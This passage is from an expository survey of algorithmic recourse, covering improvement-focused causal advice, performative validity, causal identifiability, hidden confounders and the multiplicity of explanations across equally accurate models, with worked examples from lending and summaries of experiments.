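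Researchers distinguish gaming, which changes only the model's prediction, from improvement, which also changes the real outcome. *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2021) gives the example of a car insurer whose model predicts lower risk for minivan owners because defensive drivers tend to own minivans. Buying a minivan lowers a driver's predicted risk without making them drive more carefully.

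The interventions that Karimi and colleagues propose don't solve this problem. Their graph contains the causal relations among the features but not the real outcome, and their search selects the change that alters the decision with the least effort, which is often gaming.

In *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022) change the target of the search:

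minimise cost(a; x) over the actions a, subject to P(Y = 1 after a, given x) ≥ γ

Y = 1 means that the real outcome is good, such as the applicant repaying, and γ is the required probability of that outcome. The method recommends changes only to causes of Y, because changing any other feature takes effort without improving the outcome. With a full set of causal equations, it estimates the probability for the individual. With only a causal graph, and assuming no hidden common causes, it uses the average probability for people who share the features that the action does not affect.

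Approval isn't part of the constraint, but König and colleagues prove that it usually follows. Suppose the model's average score for people who have taken the action equals their probability γ of a good outcome, and the model approves scores above t. Let η be the share it approves. Approved people score at most 1 and the rest at most t, so

γ ≤ η + (1 − η)t, and therefore η ≥ (γ − t) / (1 − t)

With γ = 0.95 and t = 0.5, the model approves at least 90%. If the adviser has only a graph, the best ordinary model meets the condition on the average score. If the adviser has the full equations, the guarantee requires a special model that also uses the person's earlier features and the action they took.

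König and colleagues tested the improvement-focused method on four simulated data sets. In one, an employer predicts programming skill from its causes, such as a university degree, and from signs of it, such as activity on the code-sharing site GitHub. Counterfactual explanations and ordinary causal recourse recommended only changes to the GitHub profile, and almost nobody who followed this advice became qualified. The improvement-focused method recommended a degree or work experience, which took more effort but made people qualified. In a simulation where every feature was a cause, so that gaming was impossible, ordinary causal recourse improved the outcome for about half the people. All the methods that needed causal knowledge were given the correct causal model, which real advisers rarely have.

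One objection is that this approach withholds easy routes to approval from people who may badly need them. König and colleagues reply that a lender who promises to honour gaming commits itself to wrong decisions, and that without such a promise applicants may waste their effort when the model changes. This reply is convincing from the lender's side, but less so for an applicant who can deposit the brother's money today and reapply tomorrow, before the model changes. König and colleagues also accept that gaming may be justified when a model performs a morally questionable task.

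They also accept that improvement-focused advice is unsuited to contesting a decision. If a model refuses someone entry to an event because it associates their country of origin with a high risk of Covid, advice to get vaccinated hides the reason for the refusal, which a counterfactual with a different country of origin would reveal.

### Advice that many people follow

When advice leads many people to game a model, it can cause the model to change so that the gaming stops working. For example, some tools automatically add daily activity to a GitHub profile. If many job applicants use them on an employer's advice, the profile no longer indicates programming skill, and the next model the employer trains may ignore it. Applicants who followed the advice could then be rejected again.

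In *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) call advice performatively valid if every profile that the original model accepts would still be accepted by the best possible model retrained on any mix of old data and data from people who followed the advice. They prove that advice has this property if, once we know someone's new features, knowing which advice they followed gives no further information about whether they are qualified.

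If there are no hidden common causes, this condition can fail in only two ways. The advice may change a feature that is an effect of the outcome, as GitHub activity is an effect of skill. Or the advice may change only causes, but the original decision or the choice of advice depended on an effect of the outcome.

König and colleagues construct an example of the second problem, which is harder to see. Half of all applicants have a degree. Each applicant has an unobserved level of autonomy, spread evenly between 0 and 1. An applicant with a degree is qualified if their autonomy exceeds 0.45, and an applicant without one needs more than 0.55. Everyone with a degree is active on GitHub, but among applicants without a degree, only the qualified ones are active. The model accepts applicants with degrees, 55% of whom are qualified, and rejects those who have neither a degree nor GitHub activity.

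All the rejected applicants have an autonomy of 0.55 or less. If they follow advice to get a degree, they look exactly like the earlier graduates, but only about 18% of them, those with an autonomy between 0.45 and 0.55, are qualified. If these new graduates make up a fifth of the new training data, the qualified share of people with this profile falls to about 43%. The retrained model then rejects everyone with the profile, including people who already had a degree.

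The degree is a real improvement here, so advice can fail even when it avoids gaming. An adviser who had the full equations and required a 90% chance of becoming qualified would have ruled this advice out, because they could have calculated that a rejected applicant's chance is only 18%.

König and colleagues also prove that advice restricted to causes is performatively valid if either of two further conditions holds. One is that the unobserved influences on the outcome and its effects change independently between applications, as a patient's mood might from day to day. The other is that these influences stay the same and the old and new features carry equivalent information about them. This equivalence holds, for example, for linear equations with additive noise.

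König and colleagues tested five kinds of simulated equations and a college admissions data set, in which the model predicts first-year grades. After retraining on the admissions data, the acceptance rate of people who had followed counterfactual explanations or ordinary causal recourse fell by nearly 80%. For improvement-focused recourse, it did not fall in any setting, including three kinds of equations that the proof does not cover. The large drop is partly due to the design. Each setting had one cause and one effect, and the researchers made the effect easier to change, which led the methods that could recommend gaming to recommend it.

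These results assume that the acceptance threshold stays fixed, but König and colleagues point out in their 2021 paper that it may rise when places are limited. If a college admits 100 students and every rejected applicant improves, most of them will still be rejected.

A lender can also design its model to account for how applicants will respond. Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, study a linear scorer whose owner repeatedly gives advice, observes the results and retrains. Each action has effects through a known causal graph and can change both the features and the real outcome. They look for a stable scorer, one that retraining on the resulting data leaves unchanged, so that its advice remains valid.

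They prove that repeated retraining leads to a stable scorer if

κ < γ / (βΛ)

Here κ measures how easily people can act, and Λ grows with how strongly actions affect the features and the outcome. The constants γ and β describe the loss function's shape (this γ is unrelated to the probability above). When people respond too strongly, each new model can cause a shift as large as the last. The stable scorer is also close to the most accurate one possible, and the gap shrinks as κ and Λ decrease.

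Avasarala and colleagues found that full retraining settled on simulated loans when κ was small, but not when it was 5, 10 or 15. On data from 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan, it settled for every value they tried. The theorem's condition guaranteed this only for κ below about 0.00000001, so a lender could not use it to decide whether retraining is safe. Stability also doesn't rule out gaming, because their method minimises the scorer's prediction error after people respond and does not require that anyone become a better borrower.

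## Can data settle which causal assumptions are right?

In most of the experiments where causal advice did well, the adviser had the correct causal model. A real adviser has to get one from data or experts, and doesn't know the graph, the equations, or the individual's counterfactual, which is what this person's other features would become after an action.

Observational data, which are records of people on whom nobody has intervened, narrow down the possible causal graphs. Randomised experiments can reveal the direction of an arrow and the average effect of an action. But even unlimited data of both kinds can't determine what would have happened to a particular individual under a different action unless the adviser also assumes something about the form of the equations.

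### Two graphs that fit the same data

Suppose income and savings vary equally across applicants and have a correlation of 0.5. A regression of savings on income then has a slope of 0.5, which fits the equation used so far, savings = 0.5 × income + U. But a regression of income on savings has the same slope, so the data fit this equation just as well:

income = 0.5 × savings + W

W is again a noise term. The arrow might point this way if, for example, people with savings can afford training that leads to better-paid jobs. If the noise terms are normally distributed, both models imply exactly the same distribution of applicants, so collecting more records would not help to choose between them.

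The applicant at (4, 1) has U = −1 under the original equation and W = 3.5 under the reversed one. The function f still requires a total of 7.

| Action | Total if income → savings | Total if savings → income |
|---|---|---|
| Raise income by 1.33 | 7.00 | 6.33 |
| Raise savings by 1.33 | 6.33 | 7.00 |
| Raise income by 2 | 8.00 | 7.00 |

The smallest single action that works under each graph fails under the other. Raising income by 2 works under both, but the change is 0.67 larger. The applicant could also fix income at 5 and savings at 2, which works whichever way the arrow points because no feature is left to respond. This is the nearest counterfactual again, and it is sound advice for anyone who can hold every feature at the stated value.

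Graphs that imply the same conditional independences form a Markov equivalence class. If education influences income and income influences savings, then among people with the same income, education carries no information about savings. The same holds if savings influences income and income influences education, or if income influences both of the others, so these three graphs belong to one class. If education and savings each influence income instead, education and savings are unrelated overall but related among people with the same income. Observational data can therefore distinguish this graph from the other three.

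Even finding the right class of causal graphs requires assumptions. Li, Sinnott and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity*, list the standard ones, including that no hidden factor influences two features and that features don't influence each other in a circle. Researchers can sometimes go further by restricting the form of the equations, for example by assuming that noise is added to the effect of the causes. *Counterfactual identifiability beyond global monotonicity* (2026) describes such restrictions as a common way to make the effects of actions identifiable. An experiment would be more convincing. If randomly chosen applicants received a pay rise and their savings grew, that would show that income affects savings, but a lender can hardly give out pay rises at random.

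### What would have happened to one person

Karimi and colleagues, in their 2020 paper on imperfect causal knowledge, show that even perfect experiments would leave a gap. They construct two models, A and B, with three features:

- X₁ is 0 or 1 with equal probability.
- X₂ is 0 whenever X₁ is 0. If X₁ is 1, X₂ is 0 or 1 with equal probability.
- X₃ depends on a noise term U₃, which is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to K. If X₁ and X₂ differ, X₃ equals X₂ when U₃ is 0 and equals X₁ otherwise. If X₁ and X₂ are the same, X₃ is U₃ in model A and K − U₃ in model B.

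Like U₃, K − U₃ is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to K. The two models therefore give the same probabilities for X₃ whatever values X₁ and X₂ have, and whether those values arose naturally or an experimenter set them. Their predictions are the same for every possible observation and experiment.

For a person with the values (1, 0, 0), X₁ and X₂ differ and X₃ is 0, so U₃ must be 0 in both models. If X₁ had been 0, X₂ would still have been 0, and X₃ would have been 0 in model A but K in model B. If a classifier approves people with a high X₃, changing X₁ to 0 would therefore bring approval under B but not under A. To find out which model is right, someone would have to observe the same person with X₁ = 1 and with X₁ = 0, under the same noise.

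Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, give a simpler case, which can be read as a story about a training course. Scores vary symmetrically around 0 for people who skip the course and around 1 for people who take it, and approval requires a score of at least 1. In one model, the course adds a point to everyone's score. In the other, it also reverses the ranking, so that someone half a point above average without the course would be half a point below average with it. Both models produce the same two distributions of scores, but they disagree about a person who skipped the course and scored 0.5: taking it would lead to 1.5 and approval in the first model, and to 0.5 and rejection in the second.

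From their example, Karimi and colleagues derive the general proposition that, unless an action has no downstream effects, an adviser cannot in general guarantee recourse without knowing the true structural equations, no matter how much data they have or what type it is. If savings do not influence income, for example, do(savings = 3) has no downstream effects. The adviser then needs no equation to predict the result, but still needs the graph to know that the exception applies.

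Even knowing which model is true is not always enough to determine a counterfactual outcome. For a person at (1, 0, 1), both models imply only that U₃ is greater than 0, so X₃ after the change remains uncertain.

*Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned SCMs* (Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman, 2023) proves that observational data determine the counterfactuals of a continuous feature if the graph is known, there are no hidden common causes, and the feature always rises with a single noise term. Under these assumptions, people keep their rank when their income changes. Someone whose savings are at the 30th percentile for their current income would also be at the 30th percentile for their new income. The applicant's savings equation has this property, but the course example does not, because the course reverses the ranking.

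Whether people keep their rank depends on the context, as *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) also points out. Thrifty people probably stay thrifty after a pay rise. But someone who saves a lot because they live rent-free with their parents may drop far down the ranking if the pay rise comes from a job in another city. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman show that when several noise terms affect a feature, models can fit the data equally well and still give different counterfactuals for the same person. They suggest estimating the largest error that could result, since a small one may be acceptable in practice.

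### Advice without the true equations

Karimi and colleagues respond to their own negative result with two methods that aim for a high probability of success instead of a guarantee.

One method replaces the single estimated equation with a probability distribution over equations. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical tool that assigns probabilities to whole curves and gives more weight to those that pass near the data. Each plausible curve implies a different noise term for the person and a different result of the action, so the adviser obtains a range of possible outcomes. They then look for the cheapest action that satisfies

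average score ≥ 0.5 + c × standard deviation of the score

where the classifier approves scores of at least 0.5 and a larger c means more caution. The method still assumes a known graph, no hidden common causes, and normally distributed noise that is added to the effect of the causes.

The other method makes no assumption about the form of the equations. It estimates the average result of an action among people who share the features that the action cannot affect. It still requires the graph to identify those features, and it assumes there are no hidden common causes.

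However, this approach ignores some of what the adviser knows about the person. Suppose U averages 0 across applicants. Average savings are then half of income, so an income of 4.67 brings the average total to 7. But this applicant saves less than average, with U = −1, and would reach only 6. A cautious margin reduces such failures by recommending larger changes to everyone.

Karimi and colleagues compared these methods with ordinary linear regression in simulations, where they could check each recommendation against the true equations. The table shows the percentage of recommendations that succeeded for each of three kinds of true equation.

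| Basis for the advice | Linear | Curved, with added noise | Noise not simply added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 100 | 54 | 98 |
| Distribution over equations | 100 | 100 | 95 |
| Average over similar people | 89 | 98 | 100 |

In a simulated loan data set with seven features and a logistic regression classifier, advice based on linear regression succeeded for only 19% of people. The success rate was 41% with a more flexible regression, 100% with the distribution over equations, and 94% with the average over similar people. Advice from the true equations required changes averaging 15.8, measured in percent of each feature's range. The linear advice required changes almost as large, at 15.4, so many of the people who followed it probably ended up just short of approval. The average change rose to 18.0 with the distribution over equations and 23.7 with the average over similar people.

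These are good results for fairly modest extra effort. But every method received the correct graph, so the results apply only to uncertainty in the equations.

### Advice that has to work under several graphs

Most work on recourse still takes the graph as given. Avasarala and colleagues leave uncertainty about it to future research. Li and colleagues (November 2026) start from a whole Markov equivalence class. They fit the Gaussian-process model to each graph in the class and search for the lowest-cost action that passes the cautious criterion under all of them. A looser version requires the action to pass under only a set share of the graphs and can weight some graphs more than others.

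There may be no action that works under every possible graph. Suppose a lender looks only at savings and the applicant can change only their income. If savings influence income and not the reverse, a pay rise would not help. As long as that graph remains possible, the strict version cannot recommend any action, even if income does in fact influence savings.

Li and colleagues show that this can worsen as the number of graphs grows. In an example with 20 features, they added the 20 graphs in the class one at a time. All 100 people could get advice with 15 graphs, but only 66 could with 17, 9 with 19, and none with all 20. They chose the classifier and the order of the graphs to produce this decline, so the example doesn't show what usually happens.

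In a larger simulation, the 20 features formed a chain, and the class contained one graph for each feature where the arrows could start. The methods estimated the equations from 128 records and then attempted to generate advice for 1,000 rejected people.

| Requirement | People who received advice | People for whom it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Works under every graph | 341 | 251 |
| Works under at least 80% of the graphs | 436 | 184 |
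| Works under one graph picked at random | 433 | 181 |

Loosening the requirement gave 95 more people advice, but 67 fewer people succeeded. The looser version did hardly better than picking a single graph at random. It allows an action to fail under four of the 20 graphs, and the true graph may be one of those four. Because the search looks for the action that takes the least effort, it can reduce effort by choosing one that fails under the graphs where success is hardest to achieve. The looser version's success rate had a standard deviation of 49 percentage points across the ten runs, as one would expect if most of the advice in a run succeeds or fails together, depending on the true graph.

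All 436 of these recommendations passed a fresh check against the fitted models, so the adviser would have had no warning. The strict version also failed for 90 people, probably because of errors in the estimated equations, since all of its recommendations succeeded in a separate test with known equations. Among people who received advice from both versions, the strict advice required about 30% more effort.

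The strict version was much more useful in small problems. With three features and six graphs, it gave advice to 906 of 1,000 people, and the advice worked for 896 of them. Using a randomly picked graph gave advice to 945 people, but it worked for 557.

Li and colleagues also used the seven-feature loan simulation. In one version, they treated two causal directions as uncertain, the one between education and income and the one between loan amount and repayment period, which gives four graphs. In a broader version, the direction between income and savings was also uncertain, which gives eight. The table shows how many of 1,000 people received advice, followed by how many succeeded.

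| Graphs | Can people change savings directly? | Works under every graph | Works under half of the graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Yes | 937 / 925 | 937 / 909 |
| 4 | No | 200 / 186 | 225 / 191 |
| 8 | Yes | 922 / 921 | 933 / 922 |
| 8 | No | 19 / 17 | 202 / 186 |

The available actions mattered far more here than the number of graphs. In all four graphs of the smaller set, savings influence no other feature, so changing them directly falls under the exception in Karimi and colleagues' proposition. People who can act on such a feature need little causal knowledge, but most of the advice disappears when they can't.

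In the last row, the looser requirement raised the number of successes from 17 to 186. Half of the eight graphs have the true direction between income and savings, so an action could fail under the other half and still be right. The eight graphs do not form a single equivalence class, because reversing the arrow between income and savings changes the conditional independences. Enough data could therefore, in principle, have ruled some of the graphs out.

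### Hidden common causes

All of these methods assume that no unrecorded factor influences more than one feature. This is hard to believe in lending, where family wealth, for example, can help people into well-paid jobs and also add to their savings.

If family wealth is a hidden common cause of income and savings, their correlation of 0.5 no longer limits b, the change in savings per extra unit of income. A strong enough influence of family wealth can produce that correlation for any value of b, including −0.5. If b is −0.5, raising income by 2 brings the applicant to only 6, although the same action worked under both graphs without a hidden cause.

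*Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems* (2019) proposes estimating the hidden factors from the recorded features with a statistical model. This works only if the recorded features contain enough information about the hidden factors, and the adviser cannot check that directly. A year later, the survey by Karimi and colleagues still listed hidden common causes as a problem for future research.

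von Kügelgen, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Recourse in Partially and Fully Confounded Settings Through Bounding Counterfactual Effects*, avoid estimating the hidden factors. They calculate the best and worst average results of an action that are compatible with the data. Their method requires features with a limited number of values, because people can then respond to an action in only a limited number of ways.

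For example, suppose income and savings can each be either low or high. There are then four types of people: those whose savings are always low, those whose savings are always high, those whose savings match their income, and those whose savings are high only when their income is low. Suppose also that 80% of people with high incomes have high savings, compared with 30% of people with low incomes. Someone with low income and low savings must be either the type whose savings are always low or the type whose savings match their income. They would have high savings if their income were high only if they were the second type.

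If there are no hidden common causes, the four types are equally common at both income levels, so between 50% and 70% of all people must have savings that follow their income. Since 70% of people on low incomes have low savings, the chance that this person's savings would rise is between 71% (50/70) and 100%. With arbitrary hidden common causes, the types can be distributed differently at each income level, and the chance can be anything from 0 to 100%. An adviser could then promise approval only if the classifier would approve someone with a high income and low savings.

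Bounds can be narrower when experts know that only some pairs of features share a hidden cause. Von Kügelgen, Agarwal and colleagues report preliminary evidence that for some people and classifiers, the worst case still leads to approval. But the guarantee holds only on average over people with the same recorded features, and the calculation grows very quickly with the number of values and direct causes. A feature with three values and two direct causes, each with three values, already has 3⁹ = 19,683 possible response types.

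### Experts, sensitivity analysis and follow-up data

Advisers can take some causal assumptions from experts who know how income, debt and education work, rather than from data. Karimi and colleagues think experts can often draw the causal graph, and some arrows are beyond dispute, since saving more money cannot change anyone's age. But they consider assumptions about the form of the equations generally untestable, and expertise about lending is not enough to determine whether a particular person would keep their rank after a pay rise.

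Confidence in a wrong graph can also lead to bad advice. Li and colleagues tested this on 500 simulated people with 20 features, using the version that requires an action to pass under graphs that hold 80% of the total weight. With equal weights on all graphs, 205 people received advice and 162 succeeded. When the true graph got 80% of the weight, 236 received advice and all of them succeeded. When a wrong graph got 80%, 258 received advice and only 38 succeeded. An adviser who saw only how many people received advice would therefore have preferred the wrong graph. Li and colleagues deliberately chose a wrong graph that exaggerated the benefits of acting, so this result is close to a worst case.

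Another reply is to use sensitivity analysis, which means repeating the calculation under different assumptions and reporting how the advice changes. This works well when the advice stays the same. Raising the applicant's income by 2 brings approval for every b of at least 0, whichever way the arrow points and whether or not there is a hidden common cause. The expert then only has to judge whether the new job would reduce the applicant's savings, which seems more realistic than asking them for a complete causal model. When the advice does change, the adviser learns only what else they would need to know.

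Plečko and colleagues add that advice concerns the next application, when some of the person's circumstances will have changed. In their example, a student's exam score is

score = X + 2 × ability − stress + sleep

where X is 1 for students who attended office hours and 0 for the others, and the pass mark is 1. A student who did not attend scores 0. If nothing else changed, attending would raise the score to exactly 1, a pass. But stress and sleep will probably be different at the second attempt. Given only the recorded score and attendance, and assuming that ability stays the same while stress and sleep vary afresh, the student's chance of passing is 50%.

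Observational data also cannot determine how much of a person's rank carries over from one attempt to the next. Plečko and colleagues describe this with a rank correlation τ, which is 1 if everyone keeps their rank and 0 if the earlier rank provides no information about the later one. Using records of 10,459 applicants for home-equity credit, they varied τ from 0.7 to 1 and found that the predicted results of an action spread out more as τ fell.

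Follow-up data can help with this unknown. A lender that gives advice can record people's features before and after they act on the advice, estimate τ from the pairs, and check whether the assumed pattern fits. In a partly simulated test with 5,000 ordinary records and 500 such pairs, the check could detect a wrong pattern. The lender learns how often an action works for people with similar records, not what would have happened to one person under identical circumstances, so this does not contradict the proposition by Karimi and colleagues. That frequency is arguably what the applicant needs for a forecast about the next application.

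Plečko and colleagues still assume a correct graph and no hidden common causes. Their data also come only from rejected people who took the advice. Reweighting can correct for differences between those people and the rest that the lender records, but the method does not apply if they also differ in something unrecorded, such as determination.

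## Why do equally accurate models give different explanations?

Data often don't determine which classifier to choose, just as they don't determine which causal graph to choose. Breiman (2001) gave the example of a regression that uses five of 30 available variables. There are about 140,000 ways to pick the five, and many of the resulting equations usually have an error within 1% of the lowest. He sketched three such equations, and only one variable appeared in more than one of them.

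In his own experiments, he could get a quite different decision tree with almost the same test error by removing a random 2 to 3% of the training data. He also trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting weights and got 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error, each giving a different picture of the data.

### Where the multiplicity comes from

Parikh (2026), in *Why are there many equally good models?*, sorts the causes into statistical, structural and procedural ones.

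Statistical multiplicity comes from limited and noisy data. If a model misjudges 20% of applicants, its accuracy measured on 1,000 of them has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so another model's one-point lead may be due to chance. On 100,000 applicants, the standard error is 0.13 points. Noise makes the problem worse because repayment also depends on events that no application form records, such as a later illness. More data reduce this kind of multiplicity but don't empty the Rashomon set if the tolerance ε stays fixed. For example, a model that is truly half a point worse than the best one will always be within a tolerance of one point.

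Collecting more data of the same kind does not remove structural multiplicity. The loss function of a neural network, for example, has many separate minima of similar depth. Some differences between these minima are harmless. Swapping two neurons together with their weights changes the network's parameters but not its outputs, so the explanations stay the same. Unrecorded variables are a more serious structural cause. Parikh also counts Markov equivalence classes as structural multiplicity, treating them as Rashomon sets with a tolerance of exactly zero. Only a different kind of data, such as experimental data, or further assumptions can narrow the choice of model.

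Procedural multiplicity comes from developers' choices, such as stopping training early or restricting the search to small decision trees. Ganesh and colleagues point out that developers make some of these choices deliberately, some by convention and some, like the random seed, arbitrarily.

Even a routine training setting can determine the explanation. In *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, Bensmail (2025) fitted 10,000 logistic regressions that use gene activity to distinguish tumours from normal tissue, one for each combination of 100 splits of the patients and 100 strengths of a penalty that keeps the weights small. Strongly and weakly penalised models differed in mean accuracy by only 0.21 percentage points. Yet the gene HMGCS2 was among the 50 most important genes in 73 of the 100 splits for the strongly penalised models, and in none for the weakly penalised ones.

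In practice these causes occur together, and it can be hard to tell which one is responsible. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) uses a broader term, "underspecified", for a training procedure that can return many models with equally good test results, even when the data and the type of model stay fixed.

One of their examples is an epidemic. In its early phase, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference. If infections grow at a rate of 0.2 a day, β = 0.3 with D = 10 fits the counts as well as β = 0.7 with D = 2. But the two models predict opposite outcomes if people had halved their contacts, which halves β. Under the first, infections would still have grown, at a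 rate of 0.15 − 0.1 = 0.05 a day. Under the second, they would have shrunk, because the growth rate would have been 0.35 − 0.5 = −0.15 a day.

### Accuracy is an average, an explanation is local

A counterfactual explanation depends on where a model's decision boundary lies near one person. Accuracy constrains this only weakly, because it summarises the model's decisions over all the data.

Suppose a second scorer g is exactly as accurate as f and approves when 0.8 × income + 1.2 × savings is at least 7. The two scores differ by 0.2 × (savings − income), so they match for anyone whose income and savings are equal. Both scorers reject the applicant at (4, 1), who gets 5 from f and 4.4 from g. But the explanation (5, 2), which scores 7 under f, scores only 6.4 under g. The alternatives (6, 1) and (4, 3) also fail under g, with scores of 6.0 and 6.8.

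Under g, the nearest approved input by straight-line distance is (5, 2.5), which is 1.80 away, compared with 1.41 under f. If distance is instead the sum of the changes, raising income, raising savings and raising both are tied under f. Under g, savings count for more, so the only nearest input comes from raising savings alone to 3.17. One bank could therefore tell an applicant that raising either income or savings would be enough, while another bank with an equally accurate model tells them that their savings were the problem.

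The two scorers disagree only about applicants who fall between their boundary lines, which cross at (3.5, 3.5) and spread apart from there. Their accuracy can be equal because few applicants fall in these gaps, or because f is right about as many of them as g. When two models disagree about a yes-or-no outcome, exactly one is wrong, so two models that are each wrong about 20% of applicants can disagree about as many as 40%.

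Counterfactuals are especially sensitive to differences between equally accurate models, because the nearest counterfactual always lies at a model's decision boundary. According to *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026), Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun found in 2023 that the predictions of good models vary most near decision boundaries, and that this variation disproportionately affects people from minority groups.

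A model can also behave almost arbitrarily in regions with little data without losing accuracy. Brunet, Anderson and Zemel (2022), in *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, trained 200 networks on simulated data with two features, changing only the random seed. They kept the best 3%, whose accuracy ranged from 93.3% to 93.6%. Their predictions diverged more in regions with less data, and the nearest decision boundary sometimes shifted considerably between networks.

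Brunet and colleagues point out that three properties can vary independently around a person: the score, its slope (how fast the score changes with each feature) and the position of the nearest boundary. The table shows this with small alterations to f. Each altered scorer depends only on the total of income and savings, still approves scores of at least 7, and differs from f in just one of the three columns.

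| Scorer | Score at (4, 1) | Gain from one more unit of income | Nearest approved input |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | 5 | 1 | (5, 2) |
| One point below f up to a total of 6, then rising twice as fast | 4 | 1 | (5, 2) |
| Flat between totals of 5 and 6, then rising twice as fast | 5 | 0 | (5, 2) |
| Same as f up to a total of 6, then rising half as fast | 5 | 1 | (5.5, 2.5) |

The last scorer requires a total of 8 for approval, but someone who examined it only at (4, 1) would see no difference from f. Neural networks and tree ensembles can bend in this way, but a straight-line scorer like g cannot.

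Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, proved that a classifier's decisions barely constrain its slopes. Given any yes-or-no classifier and an unrelated function that is bounded, continuous and reasonably smooth, they construct a new classifier that makes the same decisions everywhere. Its slopes match those of the unrelated function except in an arbitrarily thin strip along the decision boundary. They do this by shifting the function up by a constant wherever the original classifier approves and down wherever it rejects, which leaves the slopes unchanged.

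Explanations that score features by slope can differ completely between two classifiers that make the same decision on every input. Exact counterfactuals are the same for both classifiers, because they depend only on the decisions. A search that follows the slopes, like the one by Wachter and colleagues, might still end at a different point for each classifier.

The problem with slopes also arises in ordinary training. Black and colleagues found that networks trained on German credit data with similar accuracy shared, on average, fewer than two of their five most important features.

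### Correlated features

For linear models, the set of near-equivalents has a simple shape. Brunet and colleagues consider ridge regression, which predicts a weighted sum of the features. It chooses the weights that minimise the average squared error plus a penalty, of strength α, on large weights. The weights whose loss is within ε of the lowest fill an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, centred on the best ones. If the features are independent, the weight of each one can lie anywhere in an interval of width

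2 · √( ε / (v + α) )

where v is the feature's variance. Data pin down the weight of a feature that varies a lot, because a wrong weight would produce large errors.

Correlation between features tilts the ellipsoid and stretches it further. If income and savings rise and fall together, moving weight from one to the other hardly changes the predictions, which is why f and g can be so similar on average. For two features with variance 1 and correlation r, and no penalty, the interval grows by a factor of 1/√(1 − r²), which is 1.15 at r = 0.5, 2.3 at r = 0.9 and 7.1 at r = 0.99.

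Suppose ε is 0.01 and the best weight for savings is 0.15. If income and savings are independent, the near-optimal weights for savings run from 0.05 to 0.25, so higher savings help the applicant in every near-optimal model. At a correlation of 0.9, the weights run from −0.08 to 0.38. Higher savings then hurt the applicant in some of these models, and a counterfactual computed from one of them would lower the applicant's savings. Researchers can also search the ellipsoid for counterfactuals that hold under every model inside it.

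Genetics provides a real example, because many genetic variants are almost perfectly correlated. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear predictors of eye pressure, each using a different selection of variants from the same correlated clusters. All were about equally accurate on the mostly British population they were trained on. Their errors varied far more on people outside that population, and a model's accuracy in one group was only weakly correlated with its accuracy in the other (rank correlation 0.135).

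### Experiments with credit and insurance models

In 2022, Brunet and colleagues measured how much explanations differ between near-equivalent models on three public data sets, which cover missed credit card payments, serious delinquency among borrowers (Give Me Some Credit) and insurance claims by drivers (Safe Driver). They used Shapley values, which are feature scores, not counterfactuals. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the prediction when the person's own value for that feature replaces a reference value, over all combinations of the other features. A positive value means the feature raised the person's predicted risk.

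For each data set, the researchers trained 1,224 models, using logistic regression and two kinds of neural network with many settings. They kept the 36 that best ranked risky applicants above safe ones. They also trained the best configuration 100 times, changing only the random seed. For 1,000 people, they compared the explanations from every pair of models within each group.

Two explanations disagree if their top features differ or if any top feature has a different sign in each. They contradict each other if any top feature raises the predicted risk in one and lowers it in the other. The table gives the percentage of comparisons with each result when the reference values came from a sample of 100 applicants.

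| Data set | What varied | Top 3 disagree | Top 5 disagree | Top 3 contradict | Top 5 contradict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card | Model type, settings, seed | 79.4 | 90.3 | 36.5 | 54.9 |
| Credit card | Seed only | 51.1 | 67.2 | 2.3 | 9.3 |
| Give Me Some Credit | Model type, settings, seed | 59.9 | 69.8 | 11.1 | 29.0 |
| Give Me Some Credit | Seed only | 35.6 | 47.1 | 2.4 | 10.4 |
| Safe Driver | Model type, settings, seed | 76.6 | 89.2 | 13.0 | 23.6 |
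| Safe Driver | Seed only | 43.4 | 60.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Two explanations count as disagreeing even if they only swap the third and fourth features. Contradictions are more troubling, because a person could learn that their existing credit lines hurt their application when the same credit lines helped it under another good model. Contradictions were much rarer when only the seed varied. The data may account for part of that difference, because the seeds of the 36 best models also determined which records each model was trained on.

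Brunet and colleagues also changed the reference. When they compared each person with the average applicant instead of a sample, every disagreement rate rose. For models that differed only in their seed, the disagreement rate for the top three features on the credit card data rose from 51.1% to 72.1%.

Decisions varied far less than explanations. With a threshold that accepted half the applicants, two near-equivalent models disagreed on 4 to 13% of decisions. Brunet and colleagues found no reliable link between agreement on a person's prediction and agreement on its explanation. On the credit card and insurance data, the rank correlation between the models' uncertainty about a person's prediction and the agreement of their explanations ranged from −0.17 to 0.23. On Give Me Some Credit, it ranged from −0.34 to −0.58, meaning that people with more uncertain predictions tended to get less consistent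 explanations. An auditor who learns that every good model rejects an applicant therefore still knows little about whether the models' explanations agree.

These rates don't apply directly to counterfactuals. For a linear scorer with the average applicant as the reference, a feature's Shapley value is its weight times the applicant's difference from the average on that feature. If the average applicant is at (5, 3), the applicant at (4, 1) gets −1 for income and −2 for savings under f, and −0.8 and −2.4 under g. The order and signs match, so the two explanations agree by both measures in the table, yet an applicant at (5, 2) is approved under f but not under g.

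### Later measurements

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared Shapley values from five models on 24 data sets, using only cases in which all five made the same prediction. Four of the models were ensembles of decision trees and the fifth was a logistic regression. In 35% of 93,510 comparisons between two models, their rankings of the features had a correlation below 0.5. The average correlation was 0.68 between two tree ensembles but only 0.42 between a tree ensemble and the logistic regression.

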